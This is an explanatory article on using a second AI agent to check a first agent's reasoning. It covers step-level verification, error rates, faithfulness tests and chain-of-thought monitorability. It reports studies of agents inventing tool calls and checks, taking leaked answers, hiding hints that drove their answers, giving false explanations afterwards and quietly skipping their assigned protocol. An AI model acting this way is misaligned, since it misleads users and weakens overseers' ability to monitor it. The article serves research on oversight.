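# Using a second AI agent to check a first agent's reasoning, and the difficulty of confirming that either follows its protocol

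## The two-agent design and the three questions it raises

In two-agent checking, one AI system answers a question and a second examines the reasoning behind the answer. The first agent writes its reasoning as a series of steps, called a reasoning chain. The second agent reads the question and works through the chain, then either accepts it or rejects it and names the step that fails. A person or another program then uses the accepted answers and either discards the rejected ones or sends them back for a new attempt. Research papers often call the first agent the prover or generator and the second the verifier or critic.

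Designers use this arrangement when people cannot check the work themselves. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) describe a typical case in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. A powerful system can write programs to order, but its workings are too opaque for anyone to trust the code easily. A weaker system could not have written the code but may be able to tell whether it meets the specification. Hammond and Adam-Day call the weaker system "trusted". If the weaker system is a language model, that trust needs justification, because a model told to check the code may do something else and still return a verdict in the right format.

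### The two protocols

A protocol is the procedure that a designer assigns to an agent. For the first agent it might run as follows:

1. Read the problem, and work only from what it states and from established facts.
2. Derive an answer.
3. Write down, in order, every step on which the answer depends.
4. Give the final answer as the last step.
5. Where the user will treat the chain as an account of how the system reached its answer, write the steps that really led there.

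The second agent's protocol, in its plainest version, is shorter:

1. Read the problem and the numbered chain.
2. Take the steps in order, and decide whether each one follows from the problem and the steps before it.
3. At the first step that does not follow, stop and report its number and what is wrong with it.
4. Accept the chain only if every step has passed.

The duty to write the steps that actually led to the answer matters only for some uses. A mathematician who wants a proof can ignore how the system found it, since any valid proof establishes the theorem. But a loan applicant who asks why a system turned her down wants the actual reasons, and a valid argument that played no part in the decision would mislead her.

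Published checkers give the second agent different duties. *OPV* (2025), a checker for long mathematical solutions, prompts its model to repeat each step when it first checks it, in case it has missed a detail, and to end with the number of the incorrect step, or −1 if all the steps are correct. The verifier in *AgentV-RL* (2026) breaks the verification into small checks, carries them out one at a time, then reviews the whole and gives a verdict. A companion agent starts from the conclusion and traces backward to see whether the problem and known facts support it. *Dyve* (2025) checks the steps in order and stops at the first failure. It uses anywhere from one token (a word or a piece of a word) to 8,192 tokens on a step, and a one-token pass leaves no written check to inspect.

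In one prompt from *Variation in Verification* (2025), the verifier must first solve the problem itself, so solving is part of its assigned procedure. If a second agent received the four-item list above but instead solved the problem and compared answers, it would not have followed the list. Protocol adherence, meaning whether an agent carries out its assigned procedure, therefore depends on what the designer assigned, and an agent can adhere perfectly to a poor protocol.

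### Answers, steps and procedures

When the second agent accepts the first agent's reasoning, readers are likely to believe that the answer is right, that every step is valid, and that each agent did what its designer assigned. These are separate questions, and they can have different answers even in school arithmetic.

Take a club with 90 members and twice as many juniors as seniors. How many seniors does it have? A valid chain calls the number of seniors s, writes s + 2s = 90, and concludes that s = 30. A flawed chain also reaches 30. Its step 1 is that seniors are half the club, which makes 45. Its step 2 subtracts 15, for no stated reason, and arrives at 30. Three different second agents might handle the two chains like this:

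| What the second agent does | Valid chain | Flawed chain |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem again and compares answers | Accepts | Accepts |
| Checks whether each step follows | Accepts | Rejects at step 1, because a two-to-one ratio makes seniors a third of the club |
| Invents a fault | Accepts | Rejects at step 1, on the ground that half of 90 is 40 |

A user who sees "accept" beside the valid chain cannot tell which of the three agents produced that verdict. A rejection of the flawed chain rules out the agent that solves the problem again, but it could come from either the careful checker or the agent that cannot halve 90. Those two agents give the same verdicts on both chains and name the same step. Only their written reasons differ, so a user could not tell them apart under a protocol that asks only for a step number.

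The flawed chain also raises a doubt about the first agent. If it believed that seniors were half the club, it had no reason to subtract 15. It may have already worked out 30 from the correct equation, without writing that down, and then written some path to the number. It may also have guessed, and the text would look the same in either case.

Correct answers with invalid steps also appear outside invented examples. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) examines a system that either certifies a chain of mathematical steps or declines to. Of 105 certified chains, 87.6% reached the answer in the answer key. Language models that audited the same chains accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of them, depending on the rule for combining the auditors' verdicts. These lower figures reflect only the models' judgment. Nobody independently adjudicated their objections, and they read a written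 version of each chain that may have omitted some of what the system had recorded. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a test set of correct answers with broken reasoning. One item, about a collection of 60 toy cars and trucks, has the same form as the club problem.

Valid steps do not guarantee a right answer either. A chain that correctly derives 60 juniors and stops there contains no bad inference, but it has not answered the question. Similar failures occur in harder mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a pair of tests for writing and checking advanced proofs, classifies 41 of the 94 failed proofs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5-xhigh as pursuing the wrong objective or misinterpreting the problem.

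### Checking a chain step by step

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, give step-level checking a formal definition. Write x for the problem and τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_L for the L steps of the chain. A prefix is the opening part of the chain, up to and including some step. The verifier is a function h that takes the problem and a prefix. It returns YES if the last step of that prefix is a valid inference from the problem and the steps before it, and NO otherwise. To judge a whole chain, one runs h on every prefix:

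h(x, τ₁), h(x, τ₁τ₂), h(x, τ₁τ₂τ₃), …

If every output is YES, the verifier accepts the chain. Otherwise, it rejects the chain and returns the position of the earliest NO as the first faulty step. On the flawed club chain, a correct verifier outputs NO at the first prefix and returns 1. Its output at the second prefix does not matter, because the definition requires it to judge a step correctly only if the earlier steps are sound.

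The definition assumes, as Balcan and colleagues state explicitly, that someone who can see the problem and the preceding steps can judge the next one. It also does not require the chain to make progress toward an answer. A chain that stops at 60 juniors therefore passes unless the protocol separately requires a check that the last line answers the question.

Prefix checks are difficult to apply to chains in which the first agent corrects itself. Suppose the agent writes that the club has 45 seniors, notices that this would leave only 45 juniors, withdraws the claim and solves the problem properly. A strict prefix check rejects this chain at the withdrawn step. *OPV* instructs its checker to read the whole solution, because a step that looks wrong may be corrected later. The instructions in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-level checking on difficult mathematics, favor strictness and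 count a step as incorrect if it contains an error or builds on an earlier one. Two checking agents can therefore return opposite verdicts on the same chain while both follow their instructions.

A step-level checker makes a false acceptance when it passes a chain that contains an invalid step, and a false rejection when it rejects a chain whose steps are all valid. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses these terms, which are clearer than "false positive" because that term has no settled meaning in this literature. *AdvancedMathBench* uses "false positive" for an invalid proof that the checker accepted, while *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses it for a valid proof that the checker rejected.

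Current models make both errors, in proportions that vary widely between models. On the checking half of *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones, while Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Nearly all of GPT-5.5-xhigh's false rejections came from excessive strictness. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, the baseline checkers flagged nonexistent gaps and ordinary notational conventions, yet repeatedly passed proofs with real flaws.

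#### What the errors do to a long chain

Small error rates per step add up over a long chain. Suppose that a second agent wrongly flags 2% of valid steps, that it misses an invalid step 20% of the time, and that its mistakes on different steps are independent. Every chain has 50 steps, and a flawed chain has exactly one bad step. Write f for the false-alarm rate, m for the miss rate and N for the number of steps. Then:

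- a valid chain passes with probability (1 − f)ᴺ = 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%;
- a flawed chain passes with probability m(1 − f)ᴺ⁻¹ = 0.20 × 0.98⁴⁹, or about 7%.

Suppose the second agent checks 1,000 chains, 900 valid and 100 flawed, that all end in the correct answer, as both club chains do. It accepts about 328 valid chains and 7 flawed ones, so about 98% of the chains it accepts are valid. A checker that only compares final answers accepts all 1,000, so 90% of the chains it accepts are valid.

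To achieve this improvement, the step checker rejects 572 valid chains along with 93 flawed ones, so roughly six of every seven rejections are mistaken. Balcan and colleagues observe that a false rejection often does less harm than a false acceptance, because the system can ask the first agent to try again. In this example, it would need about three attempts for each acceptance, assuming each attempt is a fresh draw from the same mixture of valid and flawed chains. The mixture changes if the first agent adapts to the second agent's objections, and this feedback problem led Balcan and colleagues to their framework.

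The share of accepted chains that are valid, 98%, does not depend on chain length. Dividing the pass rate for valid chains by the pass rate for flawed ones gives (1 − f)/m = 0.98/0.20 = 4.9, which does not include N. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a chain is valid by 4.9, from 9 to 1 before the check to about 44 to 1 after it. False alarms mostly determine how many valid chains the system rejects. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which uses the same formula for valid proofs, calculates that a checker with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would pass 94% of valid 60-step proofs. The share of accepted chains that are valid depends on the miss rate and on the share of submitted chains that are valid. With a miss rate of 50%, it falls from 98% to about 95%. With the original miss rate but only half of the submitted chains valid,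 it falls to 83%.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The 7% assumes that each step after the fault still passes 98% of the time, which the formal definition does not guarantee. If the fault always came at the first step and the checker then accepted every later step, a flawed chain would pass 20% of the time, and about 94% of accepted chains would be valid. The assumption that the checker's errors are independent is also doubtful, because a checker that misunderstands a technique will probably misjudge every step that uses it. Finally, a single miss rate describes an average flawed chain. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* restricts its analysis to incorrect proofs that nobody has selected to fool the checker. A first agent that learned which faults the checker misses would raise the miss rate well above the test's estimate.

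### Completeness, soundness and the honest verifier

Balcan and colleagues call the acceptance of an incorrect step a soundness error and the flagging of a correct step a completeness error. They took the words from an older theory. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, introduced interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that has limited time, and tries to convince it that a statement is true. Such a system must meet two conditions, which Hammond and Adam-Day write with two small error bounds, ε_c and ε_s:

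- Completeness: if the statement is true, the verifier accepts the honest prover's proof with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

The two bounds must add up to less than 1. A verifier could always reach a sum of exactly 1 by ignoring the prover and accepting at random, so a lower sum shows that the exchange carried some information.

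Soundness in this original sense concerns false statements. "The club has 30 seniors" is true, so a verifier that accepts the flawed chain for it has not violated soundness. A guarantee about reasoning requires changing the statement to "every step of this chain is valid", which is in effect what Balcan and colleagues' step-level errors do. On this reading, the 50-step checker has a completeness error of about 64%. Its 7% figure is weaker than a soundness bound, because soundness must hold against every possible prover and the 7% describes only a typical flawed chain.

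An example from the 1985 paper shows where the guarantee comes from. The prover claims that a number y is not a square modulo x, meaning that no whole number's square leaves the same remainder as y when divided by x. The verifier secretly flips a coin. On heads it sends the prover a random square, and on tails a random square multiplied by y. If the claim is true, the product is never a square, so a powerful prover can tell how the coin landed. If the claim is false, both messages are random squares, and the prover can only guess. The chance that a prover with a false claim guesses correctly in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million.

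This does not depend on the prover's honesty. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the verifier need not trust the prover, or even know what machine it is. But the verifier must actually flip the coins, keep them hidden and compare the replies with them. A verifier that skipped the comparison would accept every false claim. This cannot happen in the mathematics, because both conditions fix the verifier's behavior and let only the prover's vary. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the journal version, does consider a verifier that cheats, but it analyzes only how much such a verifier could learn from the prover. It does not address whether the verifier's verdict is honest, since the verdict is for the verifier's own use.

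In two-agent checking, the second agent reports its verdict to a person who uses it without having watched the check. The second agent is a language model, and its prompt describes a procedure but does not force the model to execute it. The classical theory therefore covers only the first agent, in the role of prover, and later protocols for untrustworthy provers extend that coverage. The theory gives no reason to think that the second agent behaves like the verifier in the theorem.

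### Step-level supervision of language models

Marking individual steps came into language-model research as a training method. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning, using grade-school word problems. They asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each model-written solution, defined as a step that contains incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. The researchers then labelled all earlier steps correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect.

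They also measured two error rates separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one incorrect step. A model that learned from whether its final answers were right, with only a handful of worked examples in its prompt, had a final-answer error of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% of a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. Their trace errors differed more, at 19.8% and 11.4% respectively. Raters disagreed a good deal about what counted as a mistake. Counting only errors that both raters marked lowers the trace errors to 7.9% and 4.8%, while counting errors that either rater marked raises them to 31.7% and 18.0%. The exact size of the difference is therefore uncertain, but scoring only the final answers would have missed it.

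In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to competition mathematics on a far larger scale. Human labellers working for OpenAI produced 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, which the team used to train a process reward model, a model that estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so it falls with each step, as in the 50-step calculation. Training used labels only up to the first incorrect step. When the reward model chose among many GPT-4 solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, outperforming a model trained on final answers alone.

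"Correct" here means that the final answer matched, because the researchers graded the chosen solutions automatically by their answers. The 78.2% therefore shows that step scores help to find right answers, but it doesn't show how many of the chosen solutions were valid throughout. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), claimed that rewarding each correct step also trains a model to produce a chain of thought that humans endorse. In their experiments, Lightman and colleagues trained only the scorer and did not use such rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions. Even if the training worked as the announcement described, a chain that people endorse need not be the chain that produced the answer.

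Researchers soon began to test the checkers. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can find the erroneous step in a mathematical solution, comparing its reply with a human annotation. Process reward models generally did worse than general language models prompted to criticise the solution. *ProcessBench* warns that some of its labels may be wrong, especially for Olympiad-level problems. Locating an error is a harder test than judging whether a solution is correct, because a checker that only compares answers cannot tell where the error is. But the agent that cannot halve 90 would still score full marks on the flawed club chain.

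### The assurance gap

Someone who knows the error rates from the 50-step example and sees the second agent accept a chain will think the chain is about 98% likely to be valid. That figure holds only if the agent checked this chain the same way it checked the chains used to measure those rates. If it compared final answers instead, the right figure is 90%. If it checks half of the chains properly and compares final answers on the rest, about 92% of the accepted chains are valid. The assurance gap is the difference between the confidence an acceptance seems to give and the confidence that the evidence about both agents supports.

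The size of this gap depends on what the operator knows. It is small if the operator has good evidence that the second agent follows its protocol, even if the agent makes many mistakes, because the 98% already accounts for known mistakes. Without that evidence the gap is larger, even if the agent is in fact checking every step carefully. Watching the acceptance rate helps only a little. The step checker in the example accepts about a third of all chains and the answer comparer accepts every one, so an operator could tell them apart over a few dozen chains. But an agent that rejected two in three chains at random would have the same acceptance rate as the step checker, and only 90% of the chains it accepted would be valid.

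Test results on known chains reduce the uncertainty about whether an agent follows its protocol, but engineers of other risky systems have long refused to rely on tests alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, and that assurance also requires a thorough understanding of how the system works internally. Our understanding of how language models work internally is incomplete.

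The first agent also contributes to the gap when the user wants to know how it reached its answer. The 98% refers to the validity of the written steps. If the first agent found 30 by trial and error and then wrote s + 2s = 90, it would pass a flawless step check as easily as if it had solved the equation.

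## Whether the first agent's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

A user who needs only a valid proof can ignore how the first agent found it, but many chains report what the agent did. Suppose a company asks an agent whether to hire a supplier, and the agent writes:

1. I looked the supplier up in the public register, and its license is valid until March.
2. I searched the court records and found no judgments against it.
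3. I read its last two annual reports, and both show a profit.
4. The supplier is therefore fit to hire.

The second agent can judge whether step 4 follows from the other steps. It can also open the register itself and confirm the license. Neither check shows whether the first agent opened the register, and step 2 would read the same if the first agent had invented the court search. A record of the first agent's tool calls could show whether the search took place, but not why the agent recommended the supplier. Perhaps it did so because the request mentioned that the company's director likes this supplier.

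Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Valid reasoning can be unfaithful, as when an agent writes out the club equation after already finding 30 by trial and error. If an agent writes down a mistake it really made, its reasoning is faithful but invalid. A step checker checks only validity, so it can pass the supplier report while the company still doesn't know what the recommendation was based on.

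### Skipped steps, leaked answers and invented checks

The first agent can break its protocol in at least four ways that a reader of the chain would not notice:

- It settles on an answer first and writes the justification afterwards.
- It skips a required step, for example by reading a summary instead of the annual reports.
- It finds the answer already worked out somewhere and presents it as the result of its own research.
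- It reports a search, calculation or check that it never made.

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that research agents they had built on OpenAI models sometimes skipped steps and invented checks. An agent would take its answer from a picture's caption without analyzing the picture, or read a paper's abstract instead of the paper. Some agents found test answers that had leaked onto the web. One model, o3-mini, tended to pretend it had run code or gathered data.

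Gritta and colleagues propose a compliance score to measure such departures. For each task, they write a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the procedure the agent should follow. A language model judge reads everything the agent wrote and all its tool calls, then answers each question. The score is the share of questions answered yes, and a weighted version penalizes risky omissions more heavily.

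One of their tasks is to find how many points drivers older than 28 scored in the Formula One race after the one in which Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The 12 checklist questions include whether the agent looked up the race calendar and whether it added the points with a code interpreter. GPT-4.1 got the right total and failed only the code interpreter question, which left it with a weighted score of 84 out of 100. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the total wrong. The o3-mini agent scored 25. It skipped the calendar, picked the wrong race and pretended to run code to add the points.

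The full study covers 15 questions from GAIA, a public test for AI assistants, and 5 new ones whose answers could not have leaked. The compliance figures below are unweighted.

| Model behind the agent | Compliance, new tasks | Right answers, new tasks | Compliance, GAIA | Right answers, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9% | 4 of 5 | 83.1% | 8 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.1% | 3 of 5 | 71.1% | 5 of 15 |
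| o3-mini | 43.8% | 2 of 5 | 51.9% | 6 of 15 |

On GAIA, o3-mini answered one more question correctly than GPT-4.1-mini, although its compliance was 19 points lower. Someone who compared only the answers would have preferred the agent that invents its tool use. The scores are weak evidence about current agents because they come from 20 tasks and models from early 2025. The compliance scores also mix procedure with correctness, since some checklist items cover whether the agent named the right race or drivers.

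GPT-4.1 as judge agreed with human annotators on at least 94% of the checklist questions, but it had access to the complete record of tool calls. A second agent that receives only the written chain cannot detect that a calculation reported in the chain was never run. Even the complete record does not show whether an agent had its answer before it wrote its reasons. Researchers test for this by changing the question or the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

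### Planting a hint in the question

One common test works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint toward another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to C, because the hint then made the difference.
4. Read the chain that came with C. If the model never mentions the professor, count the chain as unfaithful.

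Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023 and concluded that chains were systematically unfaithful. The same year, Lanham and colleagues damaged the chain and measured whether the answer changed. Chen and colleagues then tried hints on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains before answering. Anthropic presented that work to the public in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). A Brazilian press account, Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hint.

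Developers have since replaced those models several times. Researchers have also become less satisfied with counting how often a model mentions a hint, partly because a hint test covers only the influence that the tester thought to plant. The 2026 experiments test whether the answer depends on the chain of thought at all, how training affects that dependence, and whether a different kind of training can strengthen it.

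### Cutting the chain short

If a model needs its chain, then stopping it halfway should change its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn this idea into a measure. They let the model write a chain of T tokens and give its answer. Then they cut the chain after the first k tokens, force the model to answer at once, and record p_k, the probability it now gives to its original answer. They repeat this for every k and compute the causal importance of reasoning:

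CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. On the club problem, a model that gives the answer 30 a probability of 0.95 at every cut has a CIR of 0. A model that gives 30 a low probability until it has written s + 2s = 90 has a higher CIR.

For their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning, Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and show the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The chain counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, and is too vague to check otherwise. They call this standard permissive because a chain can meet it with steps missing.

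The team then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, using a common method that rewards a correct final answer and ignores the reasoning. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18, causal importance ended below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a geometry puzzle, training led the model to write out slopes and line equations that it used and that others could check. On a puzzle about transforming a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the written reasoning shrank to a restatement of the instructions.

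Yu and colleagues suspected that the model, which was rewarded for right answers, stopped using its reasoning because it had never needed it for these puzzles. To test this, they trained a second copy to answer directly. On puzzles where both measures ended below 0.15, the copy that wrote out its reasoning finished about 5 points behind the copy that answered directly. On puzzles where either measure ended high, it finished 18 points ahead.

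A chain with a low CIR can still be accurate. The model might have solved s + 2s = 90 internally and then written down exactly what it did. But the answer would have been the same without the chain, so a second agent that approves the chain is approving text that didn't affect the answer. A high CIR doesn't show that the chain is complete, because the answer can also depend on a hint that the chain leaves out.

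Yu and colleagues also tried two remedies. On eight puzzles with scores near zero, they first trained the model on worked explanations from o3-mini, then rewarded right answers as before. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. The second remedy added one of the two measures to the reward. Raising one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score just by copying the question into its chain, so they also scored chains with every paraphrase of the question removed, and still found gains.

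The models are small, the tasks are puzzles, and neither reward requires the model to state its real reasons. The causal-importance reward favors reasoning chains that leave the answer open until the late steps, regardless of what those steps contain.

Altering a step gives more specific evidence than cutting the chain. For example, a tester might change "3s = 90" to "3s = 120" and see whether the answer moves from 30 to 40. An answer that stays at 30 would be ambiguous, because the model may have silently corrected the planted mistake. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets out strict rules for such edits. Each edit changes only one claim, and the tester records the expected direction of change before seeing the new answer. The paper includes a plan for testing its score but no confirmatory results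 yet.

### Inserting a reason and asking about it

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason into the model's reasoning themselves, so they knew what it was. They chose 50 questions that ask for a list of five and almost always get one particular name in the answer. When asked for the greatest scientists of the 20th century, for example, the model almost always includes Albert Einstein. The inserted sentence gave either a plausible reason to leave him out (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name) or an extreme one (the writer hates humans), and the model continued as if it had written the sentence itself. Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

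The experiment used three open models, with 100 answers per question in each condition, or 45,000 in all. When no reason was inserted, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of lists.

| Model | Name still appears, extreme reason | Name still appears, plausible reason | Admits the extreme reason | Admits the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
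| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, so these models do use the text in their reasoning. Their later explanations were much less reliable. When asked about Einstein, a model might reply that it favored scientists who did most of their work within the century, or that it wanted a range of fields.

The admission rates are low estimates, because a reply counted as an admission only if the model both restated the inserted reason and took it as its own. According to the paper's method section, only lists that dropped the expected name received the follow-up question, but according to its description of the experiment, all 30,000 altered runs did. If all of them did, the rates include lists that kept the name and so had nothing to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the name in 43.6% of the lists with a plausible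 reason, so its 35.3% admission rate could correspond to as much as 63% of the lists that dropped it. For extreme reasons, the same correction raises the rate only from 5.1% to about 7%, so the finding holds.

It is less clear that the models were hiding anything. Hao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during the false explanations correlated with patterns associated with flattery (up to 0.56) and dishonesty (up to 0.41). Those are moderate correlations in one small model. The reason also did not originate with the model, and listing famous scientists is very different from working through a multistep derivation.

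The experiment still has a practical lesson for two-agent checking. The true reason was in the model's original reasoning, where a second agent could have read it, but it was usually missing from the explanation the model gave afterwards. Many systems give the second agent a tidy justification written after the answer, which is more like that later explanation.

### Whether an unmentioned hint makes a chain unfaithful

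Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have drawn overly strong conclusions from hint tests. A model's computation happens in many parts of the model at once, so any short text about it must leave things out. In their view, a chain of thought that omits a hint the model used may be incomplete without being false.

They first repeated the hint test on three small models with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, the answer hidden in the question's metadata, and black squares that mark an option. By the usual rule, at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the chains that had failed. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. In another, they trained the model to unlearn individual steps. For one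 of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

These results show that the chains affected the answers, but not that the chains were complete. A chain can affect an answer and still omit something else that influenced it, such as the professor's hint, and the hint test checks for such omissions.

Zaman and Srivastava also drew 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. With the professor hint, one model, Gemma-3-4B, reached nearly 90% at k = 16. They take the rise as a sign that the model reasons about the hint every time and only sometimes writes it down. But this measure rises with k for any model that ever mentions the hint. If the chance of a mention is q for every chain, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁶, which reaches 90% when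 q is only 13%. A second agent usually receives one chain, and in this example that chain would omit the hint 87% of the time. For the other two kinds of hint, drawing more chains barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning it.

Their causal analysis is more persuasive. Write x for the plain question and x_h for the question with the hint, c and c_h for the chains that the model writes in response to each, and p for the probability of the hinted option. They compare two averages:

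- direct effect: p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect: p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the model receives the plain question together with a chain that it wrote with the hint present. If the hinted option becomes more likely, the hint must have had its effect through the chain, because the hint itself is no longer there. With the professor hint, this happened for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the chains did not mention the hint. Results for larger models were more mixed. With the metadata hint, the chains of Qwen-3-32B made the hinted option less likely.

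The model used to detect mentions of the hint in the chains was inaccurate, which weakens the whole study. Its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%, so most of the mentions it detected were not real and it missed most of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

There is good evidence that when an agent's written reasoning omits a hint, the rest of the reasoning is not necessarily invented. But it can still leave out a reason that someone needs to know. Suppose a system rejects a loan applicant and explains the decision by her income and debts, but would have approved her with a different postcode. Her income and debts may well have influenced the result, but the explanation does not tell her that her postcode decided it. A second agent that checks the arithmetic on her debts will not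 find this either.

### Newer models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since written reasoning can omit much and still reveal a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor.

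Two months later, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), from a team at OpenAI, described what may drive such changes. The team measured how well models reason without writing anything down, and how far they can control what they write. Models that predict text better after their initial training, and models with certain changes in architecture, reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The team calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In Yu and colleagues' puzzles, the chains contributed least where the model could do as well without them, which suggests why the first measure matters.

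Seeing the first agent's reasoning does not always help a monitor, either. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in the records of GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation.

Training can also make chains easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a chain for being informative about the model's own output. The method uses no labels and no monitor, so the model does not learn to get past a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three tested models whose chains earlier training had made harder to monitor, in one case by compressing them and in another by training against a monitor. In models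 without this problem, the chains became more relevant to the final answer, and monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. But a justification that a model writes to fit an answer it already has is also informative about that answer, so this reward alone cannot ensure that the chain records how the model reached it.

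## Whether the second agent checks the steps or solves the problem again

A second agent that can solve the problem itself can easily avoid checking the first agent's reasoning. It works out the answer, compares it with the first agent's answer, and then writes a review of each step. The review reads as though the agent followed its protocol, and its verdict on the answer is usually right. But the agent decided on its verdict before it considered any of the steps, much like a first agent that settles on an answer and justifies it afterwards.

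Some designers forbid the checker from solving the problem again. One prompt in *AgentV-RL* tells it to inspect the solution step by step and to work something out itself only where a small derivation is trivially needed. The same prompt also tells the checker to use an expected answer when looking for errors, which invites it to compare answers, although the rest of the prompt tries to prevent that.

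Solving the problem again has some value for someone who only wants a second opinion on whether 30 is correct. But that opinion covers only the answer, and it is worth little when the second agent could not have solved the problem itself.

### Why ordinary tests miss the shortcut

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe a judge that has no answer key as a hidden solver. It solves the problem, gets the right answer with probability c, and approves a submitted answer if the two match. Suppose there are k possible answers and the judge's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones. It then approves right answers with probability c and wrong ones with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). Its discriminating power, or AUC, is the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half:

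AUC = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

On questions with four options, a judge that can solve 70% of them has an AUC of 0.8, while one that can solve only 25% has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. When answers are free text, two wrong answers rarely match, so the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, where c is the fraction of problems the judge can solve. A judge that solves 95% of them then has an AUC of about 0.975.

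Suppose a test of step checking contains valid chains with right answers and flawed chains with wrong answers. The judge that solves 95% of the problems also scores 0.975 on this test without reading any of the steps. If all the chains end in the right answer, it approves 95% of the valid ones and 95% of the flawed ones, so its score drops to 0.5.

The formula describes how a checker would behave if it covertly solved the problem again, but not every checker does this. Chen and colleagues restrict the formula to questions with a single answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. They note that one step of a supplied proof may be easy to check without solving the whole problem. The judges they measured did no better than chance on research mathematics but gave usable scores on factual questions and graduate-level science.

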